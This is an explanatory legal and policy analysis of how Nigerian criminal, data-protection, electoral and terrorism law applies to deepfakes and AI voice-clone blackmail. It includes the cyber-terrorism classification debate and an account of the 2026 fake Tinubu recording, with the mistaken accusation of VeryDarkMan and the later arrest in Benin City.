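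For a false message, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant sent it over a computer network, knew it was false, and sent it for one of the listed purposes. In *TMT 2025*, Osazuwa, Akinmodun and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the Nigerian firm ǼLEX, take those purposes to be causing disorder and endangering life. If they are right, the forger in the example doesn't break subsection (1) by posting the clip, because he wanted money and then revenge. Someone who posts a deepfake to win votes or attract followers wouldn't break it either, unless he also wanted to cause disorder or endanger life.

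The woman does not commit the offence because she didn't know that the clip was false. The comedian knows that the governor never said those words, but he doesn't commit it either, because he is trying to make people laugh rather than start a riot.

Read literally, the last of the three purposes makes it a crime to send a false message for the purpose of causing that message to be sent, which would cover almost any deliberate lie online. The most likely explanation is careless drafting. In the 2015 text, similar words applied to a person who got someone else to send the message, and the 2024 version seems to have turned this second way of committing the offence into a third purpose. The law firm folegal nevertheless praises the amendment for its "clarity and certainty". The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) had warned that the definition remained too broad, and police have charged journalists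 under the new wording. CPJ has the better argument, because a criminal law shouldn't depend on judges ignoring a phrase that makes no sense.

The ban on pornographic messages applies to fabricated nude images, including those of private women. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the image is fake or that the woman didn't consent to its circulation, which makes the case easier. But this also means that subsection (1) treats a forger who humiliates a former partner the same as someone who sends ordinary adult pornography, because the offence concerns indecency rather than what the forger did to her.

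This wording was still current in September 2025, despite rumours on Facebook of a new Cybercrimes Act. DUBAWA found in *Did Nigeria’s National Assembly pass a new Cybercrime Act into law?* that the Senate was in recess when the law supposedly passed.

### Section 24: threats and extortion

Subsection (2) covers blackmail. It applies to anyone who knowingly or intentionally sends a communication over a computer network that threatens to harm someone's property or reputation, or to accuse someone of a crime, in order to extort money or another thing of value. The penalty is five years in prison, a fine of at least 15 million naira, or both. It rises to ten years and a minimum of 25 million naira if the blackmailer threatens to kidnap or physically harm someone. The higher penalty also applies to bullying, threatening or harassing messages that put a person in fear of death or violence. Published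 descriptions of the 2024 amendment mention changes only to subsection (1).

The forger in the example commits this offence when he sends his demand on WhatsApp, even though the governor refused. The prosecutor would not need to prove how he made the clip or that it was fake, since threatening to release a genuine recording for money is equally criminal. That avoids the hardest problem of evidence in most deepfake cases. A court can also order a defendant to leave the victim alone while the case is running.

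The main doubt is whether the law covers blackmailers who want something other than money. If the forger had told the governor to drop out of the race or sack a commissioner, "other thing of value" might include that political favour, but a court could also decide that the phrase means property. The coalition said it was worried about intimidation as well as extortion, so a new law could sensibly close this gap, and adding a few words to subsection (2) would be enough.

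### The Criminal Code and the Penal Code

Nigeria's two older codes also apply to what people do online. The Criminal Code is the basis of criminal law in the southern states, and the Penal Code in the northern states and Abuja. Many states have passed their own versions, so section numbers and penalties vary. The section numbers and penalties below come from the federal Criminal Code and the original Penal Code.

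Section 376 of the Criminal Code closely matches the governor's case. It sets a maximum of seven years in prison for anyone who publishes defamatory material, threatens to publish it or offers to hold it back, with intent to extort money or obtain some other benefit. The code's wording is "property or benefit of any kind", so a demand that a candidate withdraw fits better here than under section 24. The forger is guilty under section 376, and would be even if he had made his demand in person.

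The Penal Code, which applies in northern states, is harder to use here because extortion requires the frightened victim to hand something over, and the governor didn't. A prosecutor there could instead charge attempted extortion or criminal intimidation, which includes threatening a person's reputation to make him do something he has no legal duty to do. That form of intimidation carries up to two years in prison.

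Both codes also make defamation a crime. Under section 375 of the Criminal Code, a person who publishes defamatory material faces up to one year in prison, or two years if he knows it to be false. Defamatory material is anything likely to injure a person's reputation by exposing him to hatred, contempt or ridicule, and the definition expressly includes "audible sounds". Under sections 391 and 392 of the Penal Code, the maximum is two years, and the offender must intend to harm a person's reputation or have reason to believe he will. That code covers words "reproduced by mechanical means", which should include a cloned voice.

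The forger commits defamation under either code. More troublingly, the woman and the comedian could also be guilty. The woman published a damaging and false accusation when she forwarded the clip, and under the Criminal Code her honest mistake only reduces the maximum sentence from two years to one. She would have to rely on the code's defences for people who publish in good faith, for example to inform someone with a legitimate interest in the matter. The comedian deliberately exposed the governor to ridicule, and the code covers defamation by "insinuation or irony". A sensible court would probably find that the joke about yams did not lower anyone's opinion of the governor, but the code has no clear exception for parody.

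Under section 59 of the Criminal Code, anyone who publishes or reproduces a false report likely to alarm the public or disturb the peace can be imprisoned for up to three years. A defendant who didn't know the report was false has a defence only if he proves that he took reasonable steps to check it first. The woman is probably safe because a confession to bribery is unlikely to cause public alarm, but she might not have been if the clip had shown soldiers announcing a coup.

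### Personal data

The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 regulates how people and organisations handle personal data, which is information about an identifiable individual and includes recordings of the governor's voice. Anyone who processes these recordings needs a lawful basis, such as consent, and must keep the data accurate and not misleading. The forger did not have consent and intended to mislead people.

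But breaking these rules isn't in itself a crime. The governor could sue for damages or complain to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which can order the offender to stop, compensate the victim or pay a penalty. For a small operator, the penalty is at most 2 million naira or 2 per cent of annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. Only disobeying the commission's order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. Both remedies require the governor to identify the forger, and both are too slow to help him before an election a few weeks away.

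The Act largely exempts purely personal or household uses, which probably include the woman's family chat. It also relaxes many of its rules for journalism and for artistic work in the public interest, and the comedian could argue that his video qualifies.

### The Electoral Act 2026

None of the 156 sections of the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026) mentions AI, deepfakes or synthetic media, although fakes of Nigerian politicians were already common when the National Assembly passed it. Lawmakers left in place general offences, some of which fit deepfakes surprisingly well.

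Section 96, on campaign conduct, prohibits abusive language likely to injure religious, ethnic, tribal or sectional feelings, and slanderous language designed or likely to provoke a violent reaction. The penalties apply only to political parties, aspirants and candidates. A candidate faces a fine of up to 5 million naira or 12 months in prison, and a party faces a fine of 10 million naira for a first offence. The section punishes helpers only if they help to organise physical force. None of the three people in the example is a politician, so none commits this offence. A rival candidate who ordered the clip might be liable, but the prosecutor would still have to show that its language was likely to cause violence or offend a particular group, and a calm confession to bribery may not do either.

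Section 127 is more useful. It punishes anyone who, before or during an election, publishes a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct. The statement must be "calculated" to damage the candidate's chances or help another candidate, and the publisher must have had no reasonable grounds for believing it. The forger probably commits this offence. He might argue he cared only about the money, but courts sometimes read "calculated" as "likely" rather than "intended".

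The woman's honest belief may not protect her, because she also needs reasonable grounds for it. She probably has them if the clip came from a news site, but perhaps not if it came from an anonymous account with few followers. The comedian has the better defence, because few people would treat a labelled joke as a statement about the governor's conduct.

A separate part of section 127 makes it an offence to publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. This is unusually relevant in December 2026, while the opposition parties argue over who should stand aside. The offence already covers a cloned recording of Atiku or Obi stepping down, which would be easy to believe.

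The penalties in section 127 are light, at most a fine of 200,000 naira (about $120 at the exchange rate CPJ used), six months in prison, or both. The section also protects only candidates, whom the Act defines as people who have secured a party's nomination. It doesn't cover a minister, the head of the state oil company or INEC's own chairman unless a party nominates them for office. It would not have applied to the fakes of Obi and Tinubu that circulated in 2025, because neither man yet had a nomination for 2027.

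Section 131, titled "undue influence", covers only paying voters and accepting such payment, so it doesn't apply to deepfakes. The penalty is a fine of 500,000 naira, 12 months in prison, or both. A prosecutor might instead use section 132, which covers anyone who uses "a fraudulent device or contrivance" to prevent people from voting freely or to persuade them to vote or not to vote. The penalty is a fine of 2 million naira or three years in prison. A cloned voice telling voters that the poll had moved to another day could well be such a device. The governor's clip is a harder case, because the prosecutor would have to find a voter whose vote it changed.

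Two other offences get too little attention. Section 124 punishes anyone who publishes an election result knowing it to be false with four years in prison, so publishing a deepfake of an official announcing invented figures would be a serious crime. Section 100 makes it an offence to circulate material for or against a party or candidate, in print or electronically, on polling day or in the 24 hours before it. An individual faces a fine of 3 million to 5 million naira, six months in prison, or both.

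Section 100 applies to true statements as well as false ones. Sharing a recording like the one in which Atiku seemed to plot vote-rigging, which spread the day before the 2023 election, would break it. On a literal reading, sending a cousin an accurate WhatsApp message urging them to vote for Obi would also break it. The minimum fine for that message is 15 times the maximum fine for lying about a candidate's character a week earlier. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this.

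INEC's own lawyers, or lawyers it appoints, have to bring any prosecution under the Act. The governor can't do it himself.

### What each person has done

The table assumes that the case happened in a southern state and that nobody posted anything in the last 24 hours before the vote.

| Law | The forger | The woman who forwards the clip | The comedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrimes Act, section 13: forgery | Yes, on the plain wording | No | No |
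| Cybercrimes Act, section 22: impersonation | Probably | No | No |
| Cybercrimes Act, section 24(1): false message | Only if he wanted disorder or danger to life | No | No |
| Cybercrimes Act, section 24(2): extortion | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal Code, section 376: extortion by defamation | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal Code, section 375: defamation | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely, but no clear exception |
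| Electoral Act, section 96: campaign conduct | No | No | No |
| Electoral Act, section 127: false statement | Probably | Only if her belief was unreasonable | Unlikely |
| Electoral Act, section 131: undue influence | No | No | No |
| Data Protection Act | A breach, but not in itself a crime | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The two extortion offences apply most clearly to the forger, and he commits both before he posts anything. The coalition uses its strongest language about "AI-generated blackmail", but its demand is weakest there because the conduct is already a crime. Classing it as cyber-terrorism, which carries a life sentence under section 18 of the Cybercrimes Act, would change only the punishment.

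### The gaps

If the forger posts the same clip without demanding money from the governor, neither extortion offence applies. Section 24(1) doesn't apply either, unless he wanted to cause disorder or danger to life. He may still be guilty of defamation and of making a false statement about a candidate, but the penalties are light, and the second offence applies only if the governor is running for election.

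Some deepfakes don't damage anyone's reputation. The videos in which Elon Musk and Donald Trump seemed to endorse Obi flattered him and contained no false claims about his character or conduct, and a fabricated picture of a huge rally also flatters the candidate. Neither defamation law nor section 127 covers such material. It may still mislead voters, but the only Electoral Act offence that applies to it is the blanket ban on campaigning in the final day.

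Gatefield, the advocacy firm that forecast the scale of online abuse of women, points out that Nigerian law has no clear definition of a deepfake or of synthetic media, as allAfrica reported in February. This matters less for blackmail, which is a crime whatever the method, than for rules about the technology itself. Gatefield wants companies to have to label AI-generated content, and they would need a definition to know what to label. It also wants platforms to have to remove harmful AI-generated material within 24 to 48 hours. None of the offences above directly requires Facebook to take down the governor's clip. With an election weeks away, he would probably care more about getting it removed than about a conviction the following year.

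Better definitions wouldn't help much either if the police couldn't find the forger. Akpoghome and Worluh-Okolie conclude in *An Analysis of the Legal Framework on Cybercrime in Nigeria* that changing technology, disputes over jurisdiction and low public awareness hold back enforcement, and they recommend more money and training for the agencies involved. Nobody opened a criminal investigation into the fake nude image of Ayra Starr, for instance, although sending pornographic images over the internet was already an offence.

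Whether a deepfake that neither threatens nor defames anyone is a crime depends mostly on how section 13 is read. Read literally, the section already makes it an offence to create a deepfake to deceive people, whether it imitates a politician or a private citizen. The penalty is at least three years in prison or a fine of at least 7 million naira. This reading would cover someone who fakes a voice message from his brother as a practical joke. On the narrower reading, section 13 is about forged records, and a person who fakes a political endorsement commits no obvious crime. Lawmakers could settle the question by amending the section, but they would also have to decide whether deceiving people is enough for a conviction or whether the forger must also intend some harm.

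## What would change if AI blackmail were classed as cyber-terrorism?

Someone who used a deepfake to extort money could face life in prison instead of five years, and a court could order their detention for 60 days at a time while investigators built a case. The National Assembly would have to change the law first, because most AI blackmail is done for money and not to advance a cause, which puts it outside Nigeria's definition of terrorism. A deepfake made to start ethnic or religious killing probably already counts as terrorism.

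### The offence in section 18

Section 18 of the Cybercrimes Act makes it a crime to access a computer, or cause someone else to access one, for purposes of terrorism. The offender is "liable" to life imprisonment, which Nigerian courts usually read as a maximum sentence. Anyone who makes a deepfake uses a computer, so a prosecution would depend on the meaning of terrorism.

For that meaning, section 18 refers to the *Terrorism (Prevention) Act, 2011*, which the National Assembly has since replaced with the *Terrorism (Prevention and Prohibition) Act, 2022*. The 2024 amendment to the Cybercrimes Act changed sections 17 and 21 but nothing in between, so the old reference remains. This doesn't create a loophole, because section 4 of the Interpretation Act, in the text published by Laws of Nigeria, treats a reference to a repealed law as a reference to its replacement.

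The 2011 definition covered harmful acts done deliberately and with "malice, aforethought", which could include blackmail for money. The 2022 definition that replaced it requires an ideological aim, which a blackmailer who only wants money doesn't have.

### What counts as an act of terrorism

Section 2 of the 2022 Act has four elements:

1. The person acts wilfully.
2. He intends to further a political, religious, racial or ethnic ideology.
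3. The act affects a country, government or population in one of six ways. It may seriously harm the country, unduly compel the government to do something, seriously intimidate a population, seriously destabilise the country's basic structures, influence the government through intimidation or coercion, or breach a treaty that binds Nigeria.
4. The act involves or causes one of 14 listed things. Most are physical, such as killing, kidnapping, bombing and hijacking. The thirteenth is spreading information "calculated to cause panic, evoke violence or intimidate a government, person or group".

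The drafting leaves some doubt about how the six effects and the list of 14 fit together. They form a single series with one "and", just before the final entry. Read literally, this would require all six effects, so a bomber who had breached no treaty would not be covered. The most sensible reading requires at least one effect and at least one item from the list.

Protests and strikes that disrupt a service are exempt, provided the organisers don't intend most of the harms in the definition. The exemption wouldn't help a satirist, because a video doesn't disrupt a service.

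### Three fakes

The forger who clones a governor's voice and demands 20 million naira to keep the clip private is not a terrorist under the present law. He frightens the governor, but he isn't furthering an ideology, and sending a clip to one person may not count as spreading it. That could change if he belonged to a separatist movement and demanded the release of its prisoners, since he would then be coercing a government for a political cause.

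A campaign worker might post a fabricated confession to discredit a rival candidate. Wanting a candidate to win is not obviously the same as furthering an ideology, although a prosecutor could argue that parties stand for political ideas. The prosecutor could also argue that a stolen election "may seriously harm" the country. But the clip is meant to change people's minds, so it doesn't fit the fourth element unless it also causes panic, provokes violence or intimidates somebody.

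The third forger wants to drive herders out of his district. He clones the voice of a herders' leader to announce a raid on farming villages, hoping the farmers will attack first. His act meets the definition even if nobody dies, because his aim is ethnic, the clip would terrify a population, and he intends it to provoke violence.

| | Extorting money from a governor | Discrediting a candidate | Starting communal violence |
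|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological aim | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Serious effect on the country, government or population | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
| Panic, violence or intimidation | Intimidation, but perhaps not "spreading" | No | Yes |
| Terrorism now? | No | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Amendment needed? | Yes | Yes | No |

Requiring an ideological motive can produce strange results. If the third forger had made the same clip to earn advertising money, he would not be a terrorist, even if the clip led to a massacre. The fake newsreader video about soldiers guarding cattle in Yelwata would be hard to classify because prosecutors would first have to find out why somebody made it.

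### A policy statement or a new law

The president could immediately recognise AI blackmail as a national security threat and tell the agencies to prioritise such cases and assign more staff to them. But he could not change who counts as a terrorist under the statute.

Nigeria's 2021 National Cybersecurity Policy and Strategy already lists election interference and cyber-terrorism among the recurring threats to the country, according to *National cybersecurity policy and citizens’ digital rights in Nigeria* (Osimen, Wonosikou and Odeigah, 2025). A fake made to swing an election is a form of election interference, so the government would not need a new announcement to recognise it as a threat.

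A policy statement could still have some effect in court. The twelfth item on the 2022 Act's list concerns disruption of emergency services, but its garbled wording ends with "acts prejudicial to national security or public safety". A prosecutor could read those words as a separate category and cite the president's statement as evidence that deepfakes belong in it. That reading might cover the case of the discredited candidate. The judge wouldn't have to agree, and the prosecutor would still need to prove an ideological aim.

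Lawmakers could add AI blackmail to section 18. This would raise the maximum sentence, but it might have little other effect, because the main detention powers in the 2022 Act apply to suspects "under this Act". To apply the whole 2022 Act to AI blackmail, they would have to amend the Act itself. Adding deepfakes to its list of 14 wouldn't be enough, because everything on the list requires an ideological aim. Removing that requirement would cover the blackmailer, but it could also make a gangster who terrorises a neighbourhood for profit a terrorist in law. Creating a separate offence within the Act would avoid that problem. Any of these changes would cover only later conduct, because the constitution bars retrospective criminal laws.

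### From arrest to trial

Suppose the National Assembly had made AI blackmail a terrorism offence under the 2022 Act, and officers arrested the governor's blackmailer in early January. In an urgent case they could search his home without a warrant, as long as they sent the Attorney-General a report within 90 days justifying the search. For the first 24 or 48 hours they could deny him a phone and contact with anyone except an agency doctor and a lawyer appointed by the government. They would need reasonable grounds to suspect that contact with anyone else would endanger evidence or people, alert other suspects, or hinder a search for terrorist property.

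A court could then order a suspect's detention for up to 60 days after hearing only the agency's side. It could renew the order until the investigation and prosecution ended, with the Attorney-General involved in each renewal. In ordinary federal cases, the Administration of Criminal Justice Act 2015 sets remand orders at 14 days at a time. A 60-day order made in early January would run past both the presidential and the state elections, so a candidate arrested on a false accusation could be detained through both before anyone tested the evidence.

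Under the Act, a court can still grant bail during the detention period, but it can put the suspect under house arrest. He would be guarded by officers and have no access to a phone, which for someone running for office would be little better than being in jail.

Investigators could also ask a court for an order to intercept a suspect's communications, with the approval of the National Security Adviser, who coordinates security policy for the president. The order could require a phone company to keep the suspect's messages and call records, or let officers plant a listening device. However, the Cybercrimes Act already allows interception with a judge's warrant, and neither law can make a phone company decrypt a WhatsApp message. Call records might still help to identify an anonymous blackmailer.

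The financial powers are much broader. A person arrested under the Act must declare everything he owns, and leaving something out on purpose carries two years in prison. A court can freeze his bank account without hearing from him if the agency reasonably suspects that the money is connected to the offence.

The government can also designate someone a terrorist without charging him. The Nigeria Sanctions Committee, which the Attorney-General chairs, recommends the designation, and the Attorney-General makes it with the president's approval. They need only reasonable grounds. Once the person's name is on the published list, banks have 24 hours to freeze all his assets, without warning him. He can ask the Attorney-General to remove his name and go to court if refused, but the Attorney-General has 60 days to answer. If the supposed deepfake showed the president, he would be both the alleged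 victim and the person who approved the designation.

The Attorney-General would take charge of the prosecution, and the Federal High Court would hear the case. That court already tries Cybercrimes Act cases, so the court would change only for a blackmailer whom a state would otherwise have charged under its own criminal code. The police and the DSS would still investigate, and the National Counter-Terrorism Centre, in the National Security Adviser's office, would coordinate policy and intelligence. The judge could close the hearing to the public or ban reports of it. Tijani (2023), in *The Effective Prosecution of the Crime of Terrorism and Terrorism Related Offences*, notes that the constitution's presumption of innocence still applies, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the accused sent the demand.

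### Victims who pay or keep quiet

The label could also hurt the victims it is supposed to protect. Section 16 of the 2022 Act sets a prison term of at least 20 years for anyone who knows something that would materially help to catch a terrorism offender and doesn't report it as soon as practicable. The section exempts lawyers who learned the information from a client in confidence, but not victims.

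A woman whose former partner threatens to send a fabricated nude image to her employer may well pay him and tell nobody. If his threat were an act of terrorism, her silence could be a crime with a far longer sentence than he would face for extortion today. She could also be at risk for paying him, because section 21 sets life imprisonment for willingly providing money while knowing that it will finance a terrorist. A decent court would probably find that a frightened victim doesn't pay "willingly", and a decent prosecutor wouldn't charge her. But blackmail works because victims are afraid of exposure, and the risk of prosecution would help the blackmailer by giving them another reason to stay silent.

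Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting victims. Neither press report of the coalition's demands suggests that it had thought about the problem.

### What the label could achieve

The best argument for the label is that some deepfakes could get people killed. If a deepfake of a general announced a coup, or one of a cleric called for revenge, police might have only hours to find the source. Powers to search without a warrant and to hold a suspect away from his phone could be valuable. But the 2022 Act already provides those powers if the forger had an ideological aim, so the argument supports using the present law in such cases. For other motives, a narrow amendment covering fakes intended to cause violence would be enough.

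Speed is a weaker argument for classing AI blackmail as cyber-terrorism when nobody is in danger, because the victim then most urgently needs the clip taken down, and the 2022 Act has no section on removing material from platforms.

Calling something terrorism may also attract money and expertise. In May 2024 allAfrica carried an official notice that cited counter-terrorism and national security as reasons to start the National Cybersecurity Fund, which the Cybercrimes Act had created. Officials made that case without a new terrorism offence. The security argument did not persuade the public, and that same month the government suspended the bank transfer levy meant to finance the fund, after an outcry.

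A life sentence deters only people who think they might be caught, so more investigators would probably deter forgers better than a longer maximum sentence.

### What it would cost

A life sentence for AI blackmail would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the law, because the punishment would depend on the tool used rather than the threat, which is what matters to the victim. Someone who threatened to release a genuine sex tape would still face five years, even though the tape might do more damage than a fake and its victim couldn't truthfully deny it. Someone who threatened to release a fake made with ordinary editing software would also face five years.

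The classification could also weaken counter-terrorism. Nigeria has fought jihadist insurgents in the north-east since 2009, and armed gangs kidnap villagers and schoolchildren across the north-west. An analyst who spends a week on a fabricated bribery confession cannot spend that week on these threats. If prosecutors treated most political fakes as terrorism, police would also find it harder to tell from the label which cases were urgent.

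Broad definitions of cyberterrorism can also be abused. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notes in a teaching module that critics say some cyberterrorism laws are too broad and let governments prosecute activists and dissidents. It concludes that defining cyberterrorism more broadly in law leads to disproportionate limits on human rights.

### Securitisation

The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver use the term "securitisation" for the process of successfully labelling a problem a security threat. Someone declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If the right audience accepts this, whether parliament, the press or the public, the government can take measures that people would normally resist. The theory concerns how people come to see a danger as existential, whether or not the danger is real.

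Osimen and colleagues applied it to Nigerian cybersecurity policy between 2015 and 2024. They interviewed 15 journalists, activists, lawyers and cybersecurity experts and compared their accounts with laws, policy papers and earlier research. They concluded that describing cyber threats as existential had made extraordinary powers easier to justify, and that the authorities had then come to use those powers routinely. They reported more surveillance, frequent removal of online content and more self-censorship.

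Their clearest example is the suspension of Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022. The government accused people of using the platform for activities that could undermine "Nigeria's corporate existence", almost a textbook securitising claim. Two days before the suspension, Twitter had deleted a post by President Buhari. In 2022 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that the suspension violated the rights to information and media freedom.

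The study describes this pattern better than it proves its cause. A government that wanted to silence critics might have done so without any talk of existential threats. The researchers also chose interviewees with direct experience of the policy's effects on civil liberties, who were likely to have complaints. They counted 25 journalists among 35 free-expression prosecutions under the Cybercrimes Act but left out ordinary fraud cases, so the count can't show how the authorities use the Act as a whole. They also name the 2011 terrorism law as one of the two main laws on surveillance, though it had been repealed three years earlier.

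Still, the theory fits the coalition's request closely. CETDI declared a threat to national security and had to persuade the government, which would gain the extra powers. In ordinary securitisation, a government has to convince somebody else. One lawyer told the researchers that the authorities enforce cybersecurity measures most vigorously when the victims are powerful. That is one person's view, but the president heads the list of potential victims, which gives some reason to take it seriously.

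Osimen and colleagues recommend that a judge or another independent body approve intrusive surveillance in advance. The 2022 Act meets that standard for intercepting messages, and it requires a court order for 60-day detention. But it does not require one before banks freeze the assets of someone the Attorney-General and the president have designated a terrorist.

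## What happened when a fake recording of President Tinubu spread?

Five weeks after the coalition's press conference, a fake recording of President Tinubu, the first name on its list, went viral. Over the next eight days, the president's spokesman called for the prosecution of a man who turned out not to have shared the recording. He also announced the arrest of a second man, who may not have made it. Six months later, there is no public record of anyone being charged.

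### The original video and the altered one

The case began with a genuine video by Martins Otse, the activist and influencer known online as VeryDarkMan. Scammers had cloned his voice in 2025. According to BBC Pidgin's *How AI-generated voice of Tinubu and edited video of VDM* (2026), he is known for confronting officials, and police have arrested him many times. BBC Pidgin dates his Instagram post to 25 May, but the ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’*, published jointly with FactCheckHub, dates it to 26 May.

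In the video, Otse answered another content creator's allegation that his necklace was a charm. He then told viewers that the next clip would show whether somebody had "cooked" the minds of Tinubu's supporters, and played a Tinubu speech from the 2023 campaign. In it, Tinubu promised reliable electricity and told Nigerians not to vote for him again if he broke the promise.

Someone kept Otse's introduction and replaced the speech with three voice notes that sounded like Tinubu. The edit was clever because the introduction would suit almost any embarrassing clip of the president.

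Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) transcribes all three recordings. In the first, the speaker says he will win the election whatever happens, and that Nigerians deserve their insecurity because they didn't want him as president. In the second, the speaker says Peter Obi has refused to step down for him, so he will make sure the insecurity affects the South-East more. In the third, the speaker says he doesn't want to end the insecurity because his party needs it to raise money for elections.

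The second note was the most dangerous. The South-East is the homeland of the Igbo, Obi's ethnic group, so a listener could take the note as a threat to punish them for having a candidate. BBC Pidgin warned that the note could cause ethnic trouble, although press reports of the case mention no violence.

Comparing the two videos proves that somebody altered Otse's post, but not that AI made the voice, because the editor could have inserted a real recording. As evidence of AI, Dubawa noted that the speaker never paused for breath and that one sentence broke off in the middle of a word. A detection program gave the three notes authenticity scores of 45, 2 and 48 out of 100, against 97 and 77 for two genuine speeches by Tinubu. Two of the three low scores are near the middle of the scale, so they would be weak evidence on their own. But the presidency called the recording a fabrication, and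 nobody has produced an original.

### The accusation against Otse

On 27 May Bayo Onanuga, the president's adviser on information and strategy, quoted a post on X that contained the altered video. He wrote that Otse should "face the weight of the law" as the "conveyor and disseminator of a fake audio". The recording was fake, but Otse had not spread it.

He seems to have trusted the post he was quoting. Its author thought the voice was an obvious fake and accused Otse of using it as propaganda. Otse's lawyers, Deji Adeyanju & Partners, said a simple check of his verified accounts would have cleared him, and they asked the security agencies to find whoever was responsible. Otse said only stupid people would believe the video, and asked why Onanuga had been silent about gunmen who had abducted teachers and pupils from a school in Oyo State.

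After the mistaken call for prosecution, another lawyer for Otse, Marshal Abubakar, wanted the authorities to investigate and prosecute Onanuga under section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act, according to Osun Defender's *VDM’s Lawyer Demands Probe, Prosecution of Bayo Onanuga Over ‘False Comments’* (2026). The legal argument is weak, because section 24 requires the sender to know that a message is false, and Onanuga apparently believed what he wrote.

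That same week, the president's office urged Nigerians to "verify information before sharing", according to TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026). BBC Pidgin's *Presidency announce arrest of suspect wey allegedly dey behind Tinubu AI-generated audio* (2026) reports that Onanuga later realised his mistake but did not correct it on social media.

### Reports that Otse shared the recording

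Some news outlets made the same mistake. The ICIR's *Presidency threatens legal action against VDM over alleged Tinubu audio* stated that Otse had played the recording and asked his followers to judge it, even though the same article quotes him asking an X user where they had found the video and how they had edited it. The OECD incident monitor also recorded that Otse had circulated the audio. On the day of the arrest, TheNigeriaLawyer still described the audio as part of his video, although fact-checkers had already shown that it was not.

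The evidence that clears Otse is much stronger. BBC Pidgin published screenshots of the two versions side by side. FactCheckHub and Dubawa each found the original on his Instagram page, and Dubawa also searched his Facebook page for anything related from the previous 72 hours. Premium Times reached the same conclusion, according to Newstrends. Otse could in theory have posted the altered version and deleted it, but nobody has produced a trace of such a post, and the copies Dubawa followed to TikTok came from other accounts.

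Reports also differed on what the voice said. BusinessDay reported a claim that Tinubu had influenced Obi to withdraw from the 2023 election. In Dubawa's transcript, the voice says he called Obi "last week" and Obi refused, which makes the remark a threat about the coming election rather than a grievance about the last one, as in BusinessDay's version.

### The arrest in Benin City

Ratel TV was one of the TikTok accounts that posted the altered video. By 29 May its post had 211 likes and 25 shares, small numbers for a clip that had drawn a response from the presidency. Other people had copied the video to Facebook, X and WhatsApp. One WhatsApp version showed the name of a second TikTok account. That account used a variation on Otse's nickname and had published six videos, all of him, but Dubawa did not find the altered video there when it checked.

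Femi Folorunsho, a content creator who investigates online claims as "Femi Unfiltered", publicly linked Ratel TV to Ifechukwu Dennis, a young man in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. On 4 June Onanuga announced that a police team under the Inspector-General had arrested Dennis. He said Dennis had "originated the fake voice". Officers reportedly took Dennis from his workplace.

The police have not explained how they identified him. Unnamed sources told Rubyjeana (*Police Arrest Suspect Over Alleged AI Voice Note Impersonating Tinubu*) that a technology expert had helped trace the recording, and that investigators alleged Dennis had "created or distributed" it. That is a much weaker allegation than Onanuga's. A clip posted from someone's account is good evidence that the account's owner distributed it, but very little evidence of who cloned the voice.

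Folorunsho then said the police had arrested the wrong man, TheNigeriaLawyer (2026) reports. He said Dennis contacted him after the first investigation went viral and showed him evidence that Dennis had only downloaded and reposted the video, supposedly from a larger anonymous page that impersonated Otse. Folorunsho said that page appeared to use AI-generated material to attract visitors and refer them to a platform called Card Cosmic through an affiliate code, which normally earns a commission. He complained that the authorities had apparently based the arrest on his preliminary video without checking it, and said he had engaged lawyers to seek Dennis's release.

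Dennis's parents also say he only spread the clip, and Otse called him "also innocent", according to BusinessDay. The parents want to protect their son, and Otse had a quarrel with Onanuga. Folorunsho is more persuasive because he was retracting his own finding, though he relied on what the suspect showed him. The second TikTok account fits his story, but nobody has shown that it was the page Dennis copied.

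Dennis remains a suspect, and the public evidence doesn't establish that he made the recording, though some of it suggests he did. A TikTok user commented that Ratel TV often added AI material to Otse's videos, but the accusation was unsupported. Dubawa had also checked an earlier post from the account, which falsely claimed that Tinubu had granted bail to the jailed separatist leader Nnamdi Kanu. That post reused footage that had been on YouTube since 2017, which is what a careless reposter would do.

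The presidency had blamed "desperate actors" trying to divide Nigerians for political gain. If whoever runs the anonymous page made the recording, they may have done it to earn commissions instead.

### No charge on record

Onanuga said the police would issue an official statement. Searches up to early December found no such statement and no report of a charge, court date, bail decision or verdict. Neither Onanuga nor any police source named the law Dennis allegedly broke.

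The police may have released him quietly, or a court may have dealt with him with no reporter present. Nigeria's constitution normally requires the police to bring a suspect before a court within a day or two, although the court can then extend the detention. After six months he should have been either charged or released, but the public can't tell which happened.

Prosecutors disclosed more about an earlier case. In July 2025 Ghali Isma'il, a TikTok user, posted videos claiming that Tinubu had died. DSS officers arrested him within days and a magistrate in Abuja sent him to prison to await trial, according to The ICIR's *Court remands TikToker for claiming Tinubu died* (2025). The first count, publishing false news with intent to cause an offence against public peace, does not depend on whether the defendant used AI.

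In the Dennis case, the police found and arrested a suspect within eight days of the clip going viral, without needing a new law. That doesn't show that existing law is enough to convict a forger, since an arrest requires only suspicion and no court is known to have tested the evidence. But the difficulty so far has been finding out who made the recording, and a new offence wouldn't have helped with that.

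Many Nigerians asked why the police could find a TikTok user so quickly when kidnappers were still holding the Oyo pupils. The comparison is a little unfair, because a content creator had already publicly named the TikTok user, while nobody had publicly named the kidnappers. But it is a reasonable complaint about priorities, which the presidency partly set. On the day of Dennis's arrest, Onanuga also announced that police had arrested someone over an alarming post about security in Abuja. The ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* reports that he said this sent a message that "reckless users" of social media would not go free.

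### Should the law treat makers and sharers differently?

Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* argues that the law should target malicious creators and protect people who act in good faith. Someone who believes a deepfake and passes it on has been deceived by a creator who meant to mislead voters. If both risk prosecution, citizens may stop sharing political material altogether, including true material, because they can't be certain what is fake.

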